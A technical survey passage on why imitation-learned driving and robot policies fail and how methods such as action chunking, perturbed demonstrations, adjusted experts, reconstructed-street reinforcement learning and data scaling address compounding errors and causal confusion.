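The theory changes when actions are continuous, as steering is. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their result covers smooth policies (similar inputs produce similar actions) that are deterministic or add only noise that doesn't depend on the situation. For some tasks of $T$ steps, the closed-loop error is at least about $1.05^T$ times the error a good learner can reach on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. This factor doubles about every 14 steps.

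What makes the result surprising is that the systems in these tasks are stable. A disturbance dies out if nobody does anything, and it also dies out under the expert's control. The core of the proof is a pair of such systems. For one choice of its parameter, a quantity $p$ changes at each step according to one of these rules:

$$\text{A: } p_{t+1} = 1.2\,p_t + 0.3\,q_t + c_t \qquad\qquad \text{B: } p_{t+1} = -0.95\,p_t + 0.3\,q_t + c_t$$

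Here $c$ is the control action and $q$ is a second quantity. In system A, $q$ also reacts to $p$ in a way that keeps the uncontrolled system stable. Every demonstration starts with $p = 0$. The expert applies $c = -0.3q$, which cancels the effect of $q$, so $p$ stays at zero. The demonstrations look identical in A and B, so the learner can't tell which system it is in.

The learner copies the response to $q$, but it also needs some response to $p$, say $kp$, for which it has no examples. Each step then multiplies any small error in $p$ by $1.2 + k$ in system A and by $-0.95 + k$ in system B. The error shrinks in A only if $k$ is below −0.2 and in B only if $k$ is above −0.05, so no $k$ works for both. The best compromise, $k = -0.125$, makes the error grow by 7.5% a step in either system. Not responding at all, even to $q$, would be safe in both systems, but it would contradict the demonstrations.

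This does not contradict Foster and colleagues, whose proof depends on the policy matching the expert's action exactly on most drives. A policy can do this when the choices are "left", "right" and "stay", but steering 2.001° when the expert steers 2° is not an exact match. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that a learner's average error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, while its chance of an exact match remains zero. Rounding the steering to a fixed list of angles makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

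The lower bound also proves only that some continuous tasks behave this badly, not that all do, and the simulated walker, whose actions are continuous, showed no such growth. If the learned policy happens to keep the system stable, the closed-loop error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data. An engineer who knew how the system responds to control could rule out policies that make it unstable. For systems that are unstable without control, however, the worst case is $2^T$, and no learning method can avoid it using the expert's demonstrations alone.

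### Ways around the lower bound

Action chunking, a common technique in robotics, can escape the bound for stable systems. The policy reads its input, then carries out a short sequence of actions before reading it again. In the example above, the harm came from a wrong response to $p$ that fed back on itself at every step. During a chunk the policy doesn't respond to $p$, and the system's natural stability shrinks the error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that fairly short chunks are enough to keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data. The robot has to execute the chunk, because predicting eight actions and using only the first gives no such protection. The proof also doesn't apply if the system is unstable without feedback.

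A second way is to act partly at random. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them step by step into an action, so it can produce different actions from the same input. Simchowitz and colleagues use a simpler system to illustrate why that might help. In this system, the error is multiplied by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$ at each step, where $\rho$ is greater than 1 and the sign is unknown. A policy can choose at random, at each step, whether to apply the correction for the positive or the negative sign. The choice is right half the time, and the error then vanishes for good. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has an error on average, but that error is enormous. This strategy is idealised, and Simchowitz and colleagues do not show that real diffusion policies learn it.

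In their simulation of a hard but stable system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Random control beat every learned policy because the system settles on its own. As the cloned policy trained, its error on held-out expert data fell while its closed-loop error rose, so choosing the version with the best open-loop score would have meant choosing one of the worst in closed loop.

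The third way is to change the data. If a few demonstrations had started with $p$ away from zero, they would have shown which system it was, because the expert's response is $-1.2p$ in A and $+0.95p$ in B. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path, even when the system would be unstable without the expert.

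Zhang and colleagues get such data by adding a small random disturbance to the expert's actions as the system executes them, while recording the actions the expert intended. The policy therefore learns to recover from the disturbance rather than reproduce it. They mix these runs with undisturbed ones, because noise also pulls the recorded paths away from the expert's normal path. Under their smoothness assumptions, one round of this is enough, without going back to the expert. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as more elaborate iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse, because its early policies moved so badly that their mistakes were of little use. Pomerleau's shifted images spread the data in much the same way, without disturbing the van.

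### Does chunking work for this reason?

Chunking helps many robots, but it may help for a different reason. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most robot policies receive only the last frame or two. A person might pause for a second before picking something up. One or two frames don't show how long the robot has been waiting, so a policy that copies the pause may wait forever. Chunking commits the policy to a longer sequence of actions, which gets the robot past the pause.

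Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation against the compounding-error explanation. They trained diffusion policies that used two camera frames to predict 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot executed before using new frames. On four simulated tasks with human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With scripted or trained experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, executing a single action was best or close to it. On a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and other hidden habits to the scripted expert restored the advantage of longer chunks.

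They then tried to reduce compounding errors directly, on the furniture task only. With 100 demonstrations from the scripted expert without hidden habits, the policy did best when it executed actions in chunks of four, which fits the theory of Simchowitz and Zhang. With 200 or more demonstrations, this advantage largely disappeared. Three rounds of human-gated DAgger, with 40 corrections each, barely changed the best chunk length.

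Giving the policy a longer memory had a much larger effect. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with two frames of memory succeeded in 50% of trials when it executed two actions at a time, and in 75% when it executed eight. With eight frames of memory, it did better executing two actions at a time (90%) than eight (60%). Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the simulated tasks showed the same pattern.

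Compounding errors seem to explain the benefit of chunking mainly when data are scarce, while the policy's lack of memory seems to explain more of it otherwise. This isn't fully settled, because Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on a difficult tool-hanging task even though the policy could see the full state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this result came from the small training set or from an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time.

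### Which assumptions fit a car

A policy that directly outputs continuous steering and speed can't achieve the exact matching that Foster and colleagues rely on. Their other main condition, that the policy can represent the expert, fails too. A human driver remembers a cyclist who is now behind a van, and a simulator program can read the cyclist's position directly, but a policy that sees only the last quarter of a second through a camera can't represent either expert exactly. Zeng's pauses are similar to waiting at a stop sign, where such a policy may be unable to tell whether it has just stopped or has been waiting for three seconds.

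The exponential lower bound applies only partly to driving. It assumes the learner does not know how the system responds to control, but engineers can measure how a car responds to steering and test whether a policy's corrections shrink over time. They know much less about how the car will respond on ice or how other drivers will react to it.

A car is also not stable in the sense that chunking requires. With the wheel held straight, a car that points slightly off its lane keeps drifting sideways. The error grows steadily rather than exponentially, but a long chunk of steering commands still leaves it uncorrected. If the policy outputs a path and a separate controller follows it, the controller can remove deviations from the path within a chunk. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for robot arms whose built-in controllers track a target position. But if the path is 30 cm too far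 right, the controller will keep the car 30 cm too far right.

How easily a mistake can be corrected varies from moment to moment. On an empty, wide road, $u$ is small, and the policy may need only a few examples of recovery. Braking too late behind a stopped lorry can cause harm that even an expert taking over could not undo. DAgger can make that mistake less frequent, but when $u$ is this large, its guarantee is little better than the original $T^2$ bound.

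All of these results concern self-induced shift. They assume that the sensors and the world behave in use as they did in training, so they give no guarantee when a camera has moved or when the car encounters fog that was absent from the training drives. DAgger could collect fog data by driving in fog, but labels cannot restore a lane line that glare has erased from the image.

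## ChauffeurNet and CARLA: imitation with much more data

Recording more human driving is easier than asking an expert to label a policy's mistakes, and by 2018 Waymo had recordings of millions of miles. Two studies from 2018 and 2019 tested how well a policy could drive after learning from a large amount of such data. Waymo's network learned from 60 days of driving and still ran into parked cars. In the CARLA simulator, a policy trained on 100 hours of driving did much worse in a new town than one trained on 10 hours.

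### A drawing of the road instead of a camera image

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo trained a driving network that receives no raw sensor data. A separate perception system finds other road users from laser and camera data, and software draws them as boxes on an overhead map. The map is 80 metres on each side and extends 64 metres ahead of the car. Other layers of the map show the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, planned route and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. The network outputs ten points for the car to follow over the next two seconds, and a controller turns them into steering and acceleration.

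ChauffeurNet is therefore not strictly an end-to-end policy, but its design makes the experiment easier to interpret. The network didn't have to recognise a car in a camera image or learn how the vehicle handles, so its failures are mostly in choosing a path.

Bansal and colleagues report training on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. (Elsewhere they give 26 million, which matches 60 days at five examples a second.) They left out motorways, where the car would need to see farther ahead, and long periods when the car stood still.

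### What 60 days of good driving left out

Imitation was enough for routine driving. Even the simplest version of the network did well at following lanes and stopping for stop signs and red lights, when tested in 20 simulated scenarios of each kind.

The policy did much worse when a parked car partly blocked its side of a two-way street. It drove around the car in 20% of the tests, hit it in 50% and got stuck behind it in 30%. When it started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve, it never recovered.

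Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) explains that expert drivers avoid near-collisions and climbing kerbs, so they rarely show a network how to recover. Sixty days of their driving can therefore contain many stop signs but hardly any narrow escapes.

### Perturbed paths and penalties

Bansal and colleagues made the missing examples by altering recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, moved the car's current position by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60°, and fitted a smooth curve through the three points. If the new position is 30 cm to the right of the original path, the curve returns to that path over the next two seconds. They discarded curves that were too tight to drive, and gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to weave.

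This is Pomerleau's idea again, but it is easier to apply to a drawing than to a camera image. Moving a box on a map does not create the image distortions, such as bent lampposts, that misled NVIDIA's networks.

Some of the bent paths ran through parked cars or over kerbs. Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose and added a penalty for collisions:

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

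$W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the map in pixels. $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's estimated probability that its own car will cover pixel $(x,y)$ at future step $k$, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. The penalty grows as the two overlap more. A second penalty grows in the same way as the car's predicted position overlaps pixels that are not road.

When the network trains only on recorded driving, the collision penalty soon has little effect, because the experts had no collisions and a network that copies them well has almost no overlap to correct. The bent paths supply overlaps, but the imitation loss still rewards the network for copying a path through a parked car. ChauffeurNet addresses this by switching off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, a technique called imitation dropout.

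The closed-loop results in *ChauffeurNet* compare five versions of the network:

| Version | Passes parked car | Hits parked car | Recovers on the curve | Slows for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Perturbed paths added | 55% | 45% | 50% | 95% |
| Penalties also added | 40% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| Same, imitation loss at half weight | 55% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
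| Same, imitation dropout instead | 90% | 10% | 100% | 85% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so the fall from 55% to 40% is a difference of only three runs and may be chance. The rise to 90% is more convincing. The remaining 10% of runs ended in collisions, but the network may not have caused all of them, because in some runs the car started too fast to steer around the parked car in time.

The final version was not better at everything. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. In an open-loop test on 10,000 examples of expert driving, it had a larger error than the imitation-only version, even though that version had hit the parked car in half its runs.

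The final network also drove a minivan on Waymo's private test track, where it handled turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software, and suggested that highly interactive situations such as merging might need reinforcement learning in simulation. In their tests on recorded traffic, the other road users followed their recorded tracks whatever the network did. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such replay insufficient and recommends simulated traffic that reacts.

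### Hiding the car's past motion

The network's input included the car's recent positions, which caused a problem unrelated to situations missing from the data. In recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can predict the stop well from the slowing alone. But when the network drives, it has to start slowing the car itself, and if it relies on that cue, it will never stop.

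Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network had to use other cues, such as the sign. They did this for all five versions in the table, so the study has no figure for driving without it. To test which cues the final network used, they erased the stop sign from the map in 20 scenarios and a stopped vehicle in 20 others. In every scenario, the network stopped when the map showed the sign or vehicle and drove on when it was erased.

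All five versions also learned from the same 60 days of recorded driving. The study therefore shows that this amount was not enough, but it did not test how another 60 days would have changed the results.

### The NoCrash tests

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues did vary the amount of data in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They built NoCrash, a set of closed-loop tests in CARLA in which the car has to complete 25 trips at each of three traffic levels: an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic. CARLA's original benchmark counted a trip as a success if the car reached its goal, even if it had hit something on the way. A NoCrash trip ends in failure if the car has a collision above a set force or runs out of time. Running a red light does not end the trip, but the researchers counted those violations separately.

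The training data came from one town with 2.9 km of road, in four kinds of weather. The tests also included a second town and two kinds of weather absent from training.

The policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction such as "turn left". It learned to imitate a simulator program. While that program drove, the software sometimes nudged the steering off course, and the researchers trained the policy on the corrections but not on the nudges. This gave the policy examples of recovering from sideways errors, which Waymo's imitation-only version lacked.

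With 10 hours of training data, it completed 97% of trips in the familiar town when the streets were empty, but only 42% in dense traffic. In the new town and new weather, the figures were 90% and 24%. Heavy traffic lowered the completion rate more than unfamiliar surroundings did, and no other method in the comparison exceeded 42% in dense traffic.

### Ten hours against a hundred

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, with four training runs for each amount. In most of the tests, 10 hours gave the best results. A more detailed comparison of two policies shows where the extra data helped and where it hurt:

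| | 10 hours, familiar town and weather | 100 hours, familiar town and weather | 10 hours, new town and weather | 100 hours, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, empty town | 97% | 96% | 91% | 55% |
| Trips completed, regular traffic | 83% | 87% | 57% | 43% |
| Trips completed, dense traffic | 43% | 42% | 25% | 13% |
| Red lights run, empty town | 47% | 27% | 64% | 78% |

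Ten times as much data made the policy much better at stopping for red lights in the familiar town but changed little else there. In the new town and weather, the extra data made every result worse. Codevilla and colleagues blame overfitting, because all 100 hours came from the same few streets, with the same buildings and a limited range of vehicles. They also noticed that the policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the data.

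More data did not always hurt. The policies in the table started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among policies that started from random weights, those trained on 100 hours of data did best, though they did worse than pretrained policies with less data.

Results also depended on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers trained the same network on the same data 12 times, changing only the seed, and estimated that this could change the success rate in dense traffic by 42%, or by 38% with pretraining. One of these policies often ran into other vehicles, while another tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time.

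So the gap between 25% and 13% in dense traffic may be partly due to chance. The fall from 91% to 55% in the empty town looks too large to be chance, because the estimated variation for pretrained policies in empty towns was only 4%. The 100-hour policy ran out of time in 42% of trips there, compared with 4% for the 10-hour policy, but it did not crash more often.

### The inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues found that many of their policies stopped and did not start again. They called this the inertia problem.

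Suppose the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds while the computer records ten frames a second. The car is stationary in all 300 frames, and the expert presses the throttle only in the last one. A policy that stays still whenever its speed is zero is right in 299 of them. Learning to respond to the light would make it right in one more, but it would have to find a small lamp in an image only 200 pixels wide, whereas it receives the speed directly as a single number.

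When the policy drives on its own, there is no expert to press the throttle and end the wait. Once it has stopped, perhaps for a good reason, it stays stopped because its speed input is zero, much as the policy that Spencer and colleagues describe keeps braking because it has just braked.

The researchers counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. They attribute this to most new recordings repeating the common behaviour, while the variety of situations grows more slowly than the amount of data.

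Without the speed as an input, the policy could not tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed, because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. Instead, the researchers also trained the part of the network that processes the image to estimate the speed. To do that, it has to detect visual cues such as free road ahead, curves and the state of the traffic lights, and the policy then depends less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, although some policies still froze.

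Engineers still test for this shortcut. *CausalVAD* (2026) feeds its driving network false speeds of zero and 100 metres per second to check whether the network relies on the speed alone or compares it with what the cameras show.

### When more information makes driving worse

The inertia problem is an example of what de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. They illustrate it with two policies that learn from the same drives. The first sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second sees the same view with the dashboard covered. The first can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light comes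 on only after the car brakes. With less information, the second has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested this idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In each, two policies with the same network design learned from the same demonstrations. One received the normal input plus the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the previous action in the control tasks, and the unaltered screen in the games.

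Both policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data, but the one with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In the game Pong, it had lower error on held-out data than the other policy but scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it went only 54% as far as the other policy and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also had more collisions on average, although those counts varied widely.

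Hiding the past actions is not always possible. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that a policy given several recent camera frames commonly learns to infer the previous action from them, even when it isn't supplied. Removing the earlier frames would also remove some of the memory a driver needs.

### Finding the real cause by intervening

Recordings show how often the expert brakes when the dashboard light is on, $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$, which is close to 1. The policy needs to learn how often the expert would brake if someone else switched the light on, $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, which is no higher than the expert's usual rate of braking because the light has no effect on the driver.

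De Haan and colleagues estimate the effect of each input by experiment. They train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs and telling it which ones are hidden. They then let it act with different subsets hidden and choose the subset that earns the highest reward. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so instead of trying them all, they fit a simple model of how much each input helps or hurts. On the two control tasks, a few dozen trials were enough to find the true causes.

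They compared this with random hiding during training alone, as in ChauffeurNet. That helped on both control tasks but only one of the three games, and it did clearly worse than their own method. However, their method needs inputs that separate neatly into causes and distractions. Camera images don't separate this way, so for the games they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. They did not test the method on realistic driving, and using it on a real road would mean trying out policies that might ignore traffic lights.

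### A dispute about the name

Spencer and colleagues object that these experiments don't show causal confusion in the technical sense, because the learner could observe every relevant variable and there was no hidden common cause. Given unlimited data covering every state and a network able to represent the expert, behaviour cloning would find the right policy. They regard the failures as covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's own actions. They accept that a hidden cause would defeat cloning even with unlimited data.

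Their own analysis is more useful than the argument about the name, because it describes when recorded data can be enough. In the easy case, the network can represent the expert exactly, and the remedy is to collect as much data as possible. If it can't, the outcome depends on a number $C$, the most by which the policy over-visits any state compared with the expert. If the policy spends 1% of its time 30 cm off centre and the expert spends 0.1%, $C$ is at least 10. The extra cost of cloning is then at most

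$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

where $T$, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same meanings as in the DAgger analysis. In the one-minute example used there, with $u = 1$, a $C$ of 10 limits the extra cost to 0.6 steps, compared with 36 in the worst case.

When $C$ is finite, Spencer and colleagues can improve on cloning without asking the expert anything new. They run the policy in a simulator to find which states it reaches, and use this to correct the training on the old recordings. If the policy reaches a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and the recordings don't show what to do there, so someone has to ask the expert, as DAgger does.

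### What more of the same data can cure

Three different faults can make a cloned policy fail. Only one is simply a lack of data, though people often describe all three that way. A policy that reacts badly to an unusual model of car may just have had too few examples. More ordinary driving will eventually supply them, but rare events accumulate slowly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which deliberately adding rare scenarios worked better than adding scenarios at random.

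Missing recovery states are harder to supply by recording more driving. If the expert strays 30 cm off centre in one frame out of 10,000, ten times as much driving yields ten times as many of those frames, which may be enough. But a careful driver avoids near-collisions on purpose, so another 60 days would add very few. Bansal and colleagues raised the recovery rate on the curve from 0% to 50% by adding altered copies of their existing recordings, without making new ones.

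More data helps least when a policy has learned to rely on the wrong cue. Ten times as many red lights produce ten times as many moments of setting off, but also ten times as many frames of standing still, so "stay still" remains right in 299 frames out of 300. A larger data set can still help if it contains enough cases in which the cue and the real cause imply different actions, and it did help in some of de Haan's tasks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which no amount of data can help, because part of the robot's training target is already among the network's inputs and copying that input is the exact solution.

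The faults can also overlap. A car that sits at a green light on an empty street is relying on the wrong cue, and it is also in a state that the expert almost never visits. That is partly why de Haan and Spencer can describe the same failure so differently. An expert who labelled that moment "go", as in DAgger, would correct both faults. Codevilla's policies still froze after training on examples of sideways recovery, which would correct neither fault.

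## LEAD and RAD: what changes in training can repair

Training on more ordinary driving did not fix the policies in ChauffeurNet and NoCrash, but other changes in training might. The strongest evidence comes from two 2025 systems. LEAD changes what the expert demonstrates, and RAD has the policy drive in computer reconstructions of real streets during training.

### When the expert knows too much

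Nguyen and colleagues started from PDM-Lite, an existing CARLA expert that reads the exact position, speed and acceleration of every road user from the simulator. TFv5, which they call the student, is a network that learns from this expert to drive using camera and lidar data. They found three mismatches between the information available to the expert and to the student.

The expert reacts to things the student can't see. Suppose one parked van in ten hides a pedestrian who is about to step out. The expert slows to 2 metres per second for those vans and passes the others at 10. All the vans look the same to the student, so if it learns by squared error, it minimises its error by passing every van at the average speed, 9.2 metres per second. More recordings would not change this, because the images don't show why the expert brakes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made the expert ignore traffic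 lights outside the camera image. They also made it ignore road users outside the student's camera view, with allowances for weather and time of day.

The expert also has exact speeds, which the student can only estimate. If an oncoming car is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, the expert has four seconds to turn across its path and can safely take 3.5. A student that copies this turn after mistaking a speed of 13 metres per second for 10 has only 3.1 seconds. The new expert treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are, so it waits for wider gaps. It also brakes for nearby hazards even when no collision is predicted, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

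The third mismatch concerns the route. The expert follows a detailed path, but TFv5 received a single target point ahead. When that point lay in the next lane, TFv5 often steered straight for it, whatever was in the way. TFv5 also took in the target point late, in a small component after the camera and lidar processing. The new student, TFv6, processes the target point together with the rest of the scene, and receives three points (previous, current and next) instead of one.

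Nguyen and colleagues tested these changes on two CARLA benchmarks. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around one difficult situation. The driving scores are averages over three training runs:

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5, original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| TFv5, LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
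| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| TFv6 with more data, more sensors and a larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |
| LEAD expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The step from 22.5 to 34.1 is the most informative. The network, the places and the amount of data were the same, and the new expert drove no better than the old one, but its driving was easier to copy. The route changes then raised the score to 42.1, nearly double the starting point, still without more data.

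The jump to 62 is harder to credit to training, because the car gained radar and a wider camera view as the data set grew from 40 to 73 hours. In a separate comparison with a smaller image network, adding lidar to a camera-only TFv6 raised its Longest6 v2 score from 43 to 52, though the lidar version's scores varied a lot between training runs.

TFv5 tended to steer toward the target point, which also brought it back whenever it drifted off its route. As a side effect of the repair that weakened this tendency, TFv6 strayed from its route more often, even though most other infractions became rarer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between TFv6 and the expert to compounding errors and an inability to recover once off the route, and they suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

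### Practising in reconstructed streets

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. It first trains a camera-based network to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving, so that reinforcement learning doesn't begin with a long period of nearly random driving.

RAD then picked 4,305 risky clips of dense traffic from the recordings and turned each into a small simulator. It used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can quickly draw from new viewpoints. If the policy steers 30 cm to the right, the next camera images show the street from that position. The policy trained in 3,968 of these scenes, and RAD used the other 337 for testing.

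The policy receives a penalty for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far away from it. Any of these also ends the attempt. The action that deserves the blame may have come several decisions earlier, so the training method passes penalties back in time:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

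Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the network's estimate of the rewards still to come from situation $s_t$. $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the credit or blame for the action at step $t$. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the car drifts into a parked van, the penalty is −1, and $V$ stayed at 0 until the crash. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, the action five decisions before the crash gets the blame for 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the penalty. Once training has lowered $V$ for a drifting car, a correction that prevents the crash gets credit.

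This deals with self-induced shift directly because, as in DAgger, the policy trains on the situations its own driving produces. As the policy improves and starts making different mistakes, the training situations change too. Unlike DAgger, RAD needs no expert labels, only a way to detect collisions and measure distances from the human path.

The best version used four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of further imitation. Its collision rate on the test scenes was 0.089, compared with 0.229 for the same network trained by imitation alone, or roughly 30 collisions instead of 77 in 337 scenes. The threefold reduction that RAD reports is relative to VADv2, another imitation-trained system, which had a rate of 0.270. Reinforcement learning without the continued imitation had a collision rate of 0.143 and followed the human path less closely.

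Gao and colleagues also gave the policy hints about which way to correct, such as to slow down if the collision was ahead or steer right if the obstacle was on the left. Without these hints, practice gave a collision rate of 0.249, no better than imitation. The policy had made its own mistakes during practice, but the penalties were too rare for it to learn much from them.

The reconstructions limit what the policy can practise. Their images become unreliable far from the recorded path, which is one reason an attempt ends when the car strays too far. The reconstructions also render pedestrians and dark scenes poorly. Other road users replay their recorded movements, so a driver behind will run into the car if it brakes harder than the human did. One of the hints is to speed up when the car is about to be hit from behind, which may be a bad lesson for real roads, where the driver behind can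 brake too.

### Reinforcement learning since RAD

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the successor to RAD, uses one network to propose paths and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, to rank them. For practice, it shifts the network's internal overhead map of the scene, much as Pomerleau shifted photographs, which takes less computation than drawing new camera images. The collision rate fell from 0.533 to 0.234. The starting figure is high partly because the researchers chose test scenes in which the imitation-trained planner tended to do badly. On a different set of risky scenes, the original RAD scored 0.281 and the new system 0.250, so RAD's 0.089 doesn't show how often it would crash elsewhere.

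Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, started with an imitation-trained policy that used a single front camera and let it learn corrections to its planned path in 64 CARLA simulators at once. Its Longest6 v2 score rose from 18.4 to 39.9, and the share of routes it completed without failure rose from zero to a quarter. TFv6, which has more sensors, scores 62 on the same benchmark through imitation alone. The comparison is rough, because Shi and colleagues report a score of 13 for another policy, SimLingo, while Nguyen and colleagues report 22. Still, it suggests that better demonstrations can help at least as much as practice. Few published results combine the two.

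### Recovery without driving

NVIDIA had earlier tried to teach recovery without letting the policy drive during training. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress the car's sensor input into 512 numbers, called a latent state. A second network, the world model, predicts the next latent state from the past ones and the policy's action.

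During training, the system sometimes continues from a state predicted by its world model instead of the recorded one. Some of these predictions are slightly off, as if the car had drifted, and the policy learns to choose actions that bring the predicted states back towards those of the human drive. The recordings can be only 1.2 seconds long. The car doesn't need the world model after training.

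In one CARLA town, this policy finished 80% of its routes without a crash, compared with 30% for a behaviour-cloned version of the same network. The researchers also overrode the steering, turning it by 30° for 0.3 seconds at a time. In the example they show, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while the other policy completed the route. In their experience, ten times as much data does not stop a cloned policy from drifting.

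The method's weakness is that the world model has also learned only from good driving. Its predictions should be reliable for small driving errors, but there is little reason to trust them for a car sliding towards a ditch.

Several newer latent world models are instead designed to give the planner a better forecast of the scene. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. DriveLaW passes the internal features of a video generator to the planner, and ResWorld predicts how the scene will change. Because a waiting pedestrian changes very little, ResWorld's forecast can give them too little weight. MOVER adds a component that looks for such cases, and reduces the average error of the planned path from 0.65 to 0.55 m in an open-loop test. The world model in which comma.ai trains its driving policy is closer to the original purpose.

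### What 8,192 hours of driving bought

If brittleness is a training problem, enough data might solve it without special experts or simulators. Naumann, Gu and colleagues tested this at NVIDIA in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), using real recordings from more than ten countries. They trained a simple camera-based policy on data sets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, with separate regions for training and testing.

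In open-loop tests, the error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead kept falling. If the error after 16 hours of data counts as 1, the error after $h$ hours is approximately

$$E(h) = 0.543 + 1.358\,h^{-0.396}$$

At 8,192 hours this gives 0.58. The first term does not shrink, so even unlimited data would leave this network with 54% of its original error. The researchers estimate that the next 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement 273,000. A larger image network matched the 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours, so the minimum error depends partly on the network and not only on the data.

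Closed-loop performance stopped improving much sooner. In a realistic simulator, the average distance before the car left the road grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h. Training on up to 32 times as much data improved the predictions but didn't keep the car on the road for longer. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift, and recommend recovery examples or closed-loop training.

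The result covers only two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and the policy trained on real images but drove using simulated ones. This difference in appearance could have caused part of the plateau, although altering the training images to reduce it did not help. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues in which open-loop and closed-loop results agreed more closely. The 1 km plateau therefore probably reflects this policy and its training method rather than a general limit on what data can do.

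### How close the best scores are to solved driving

By November 2026, the best Bench2Drive scores had almost reached the LEAD expert's 96.8. Li and colleagues report 96.5 for a system built on LEAD. Driving in CARLA is further from solved than these scores suggest, because the routes are short. TFv6 completes 86.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. If it handled each difficult situation with the same reliability, it would get through 13 in a row only 16% of the time.

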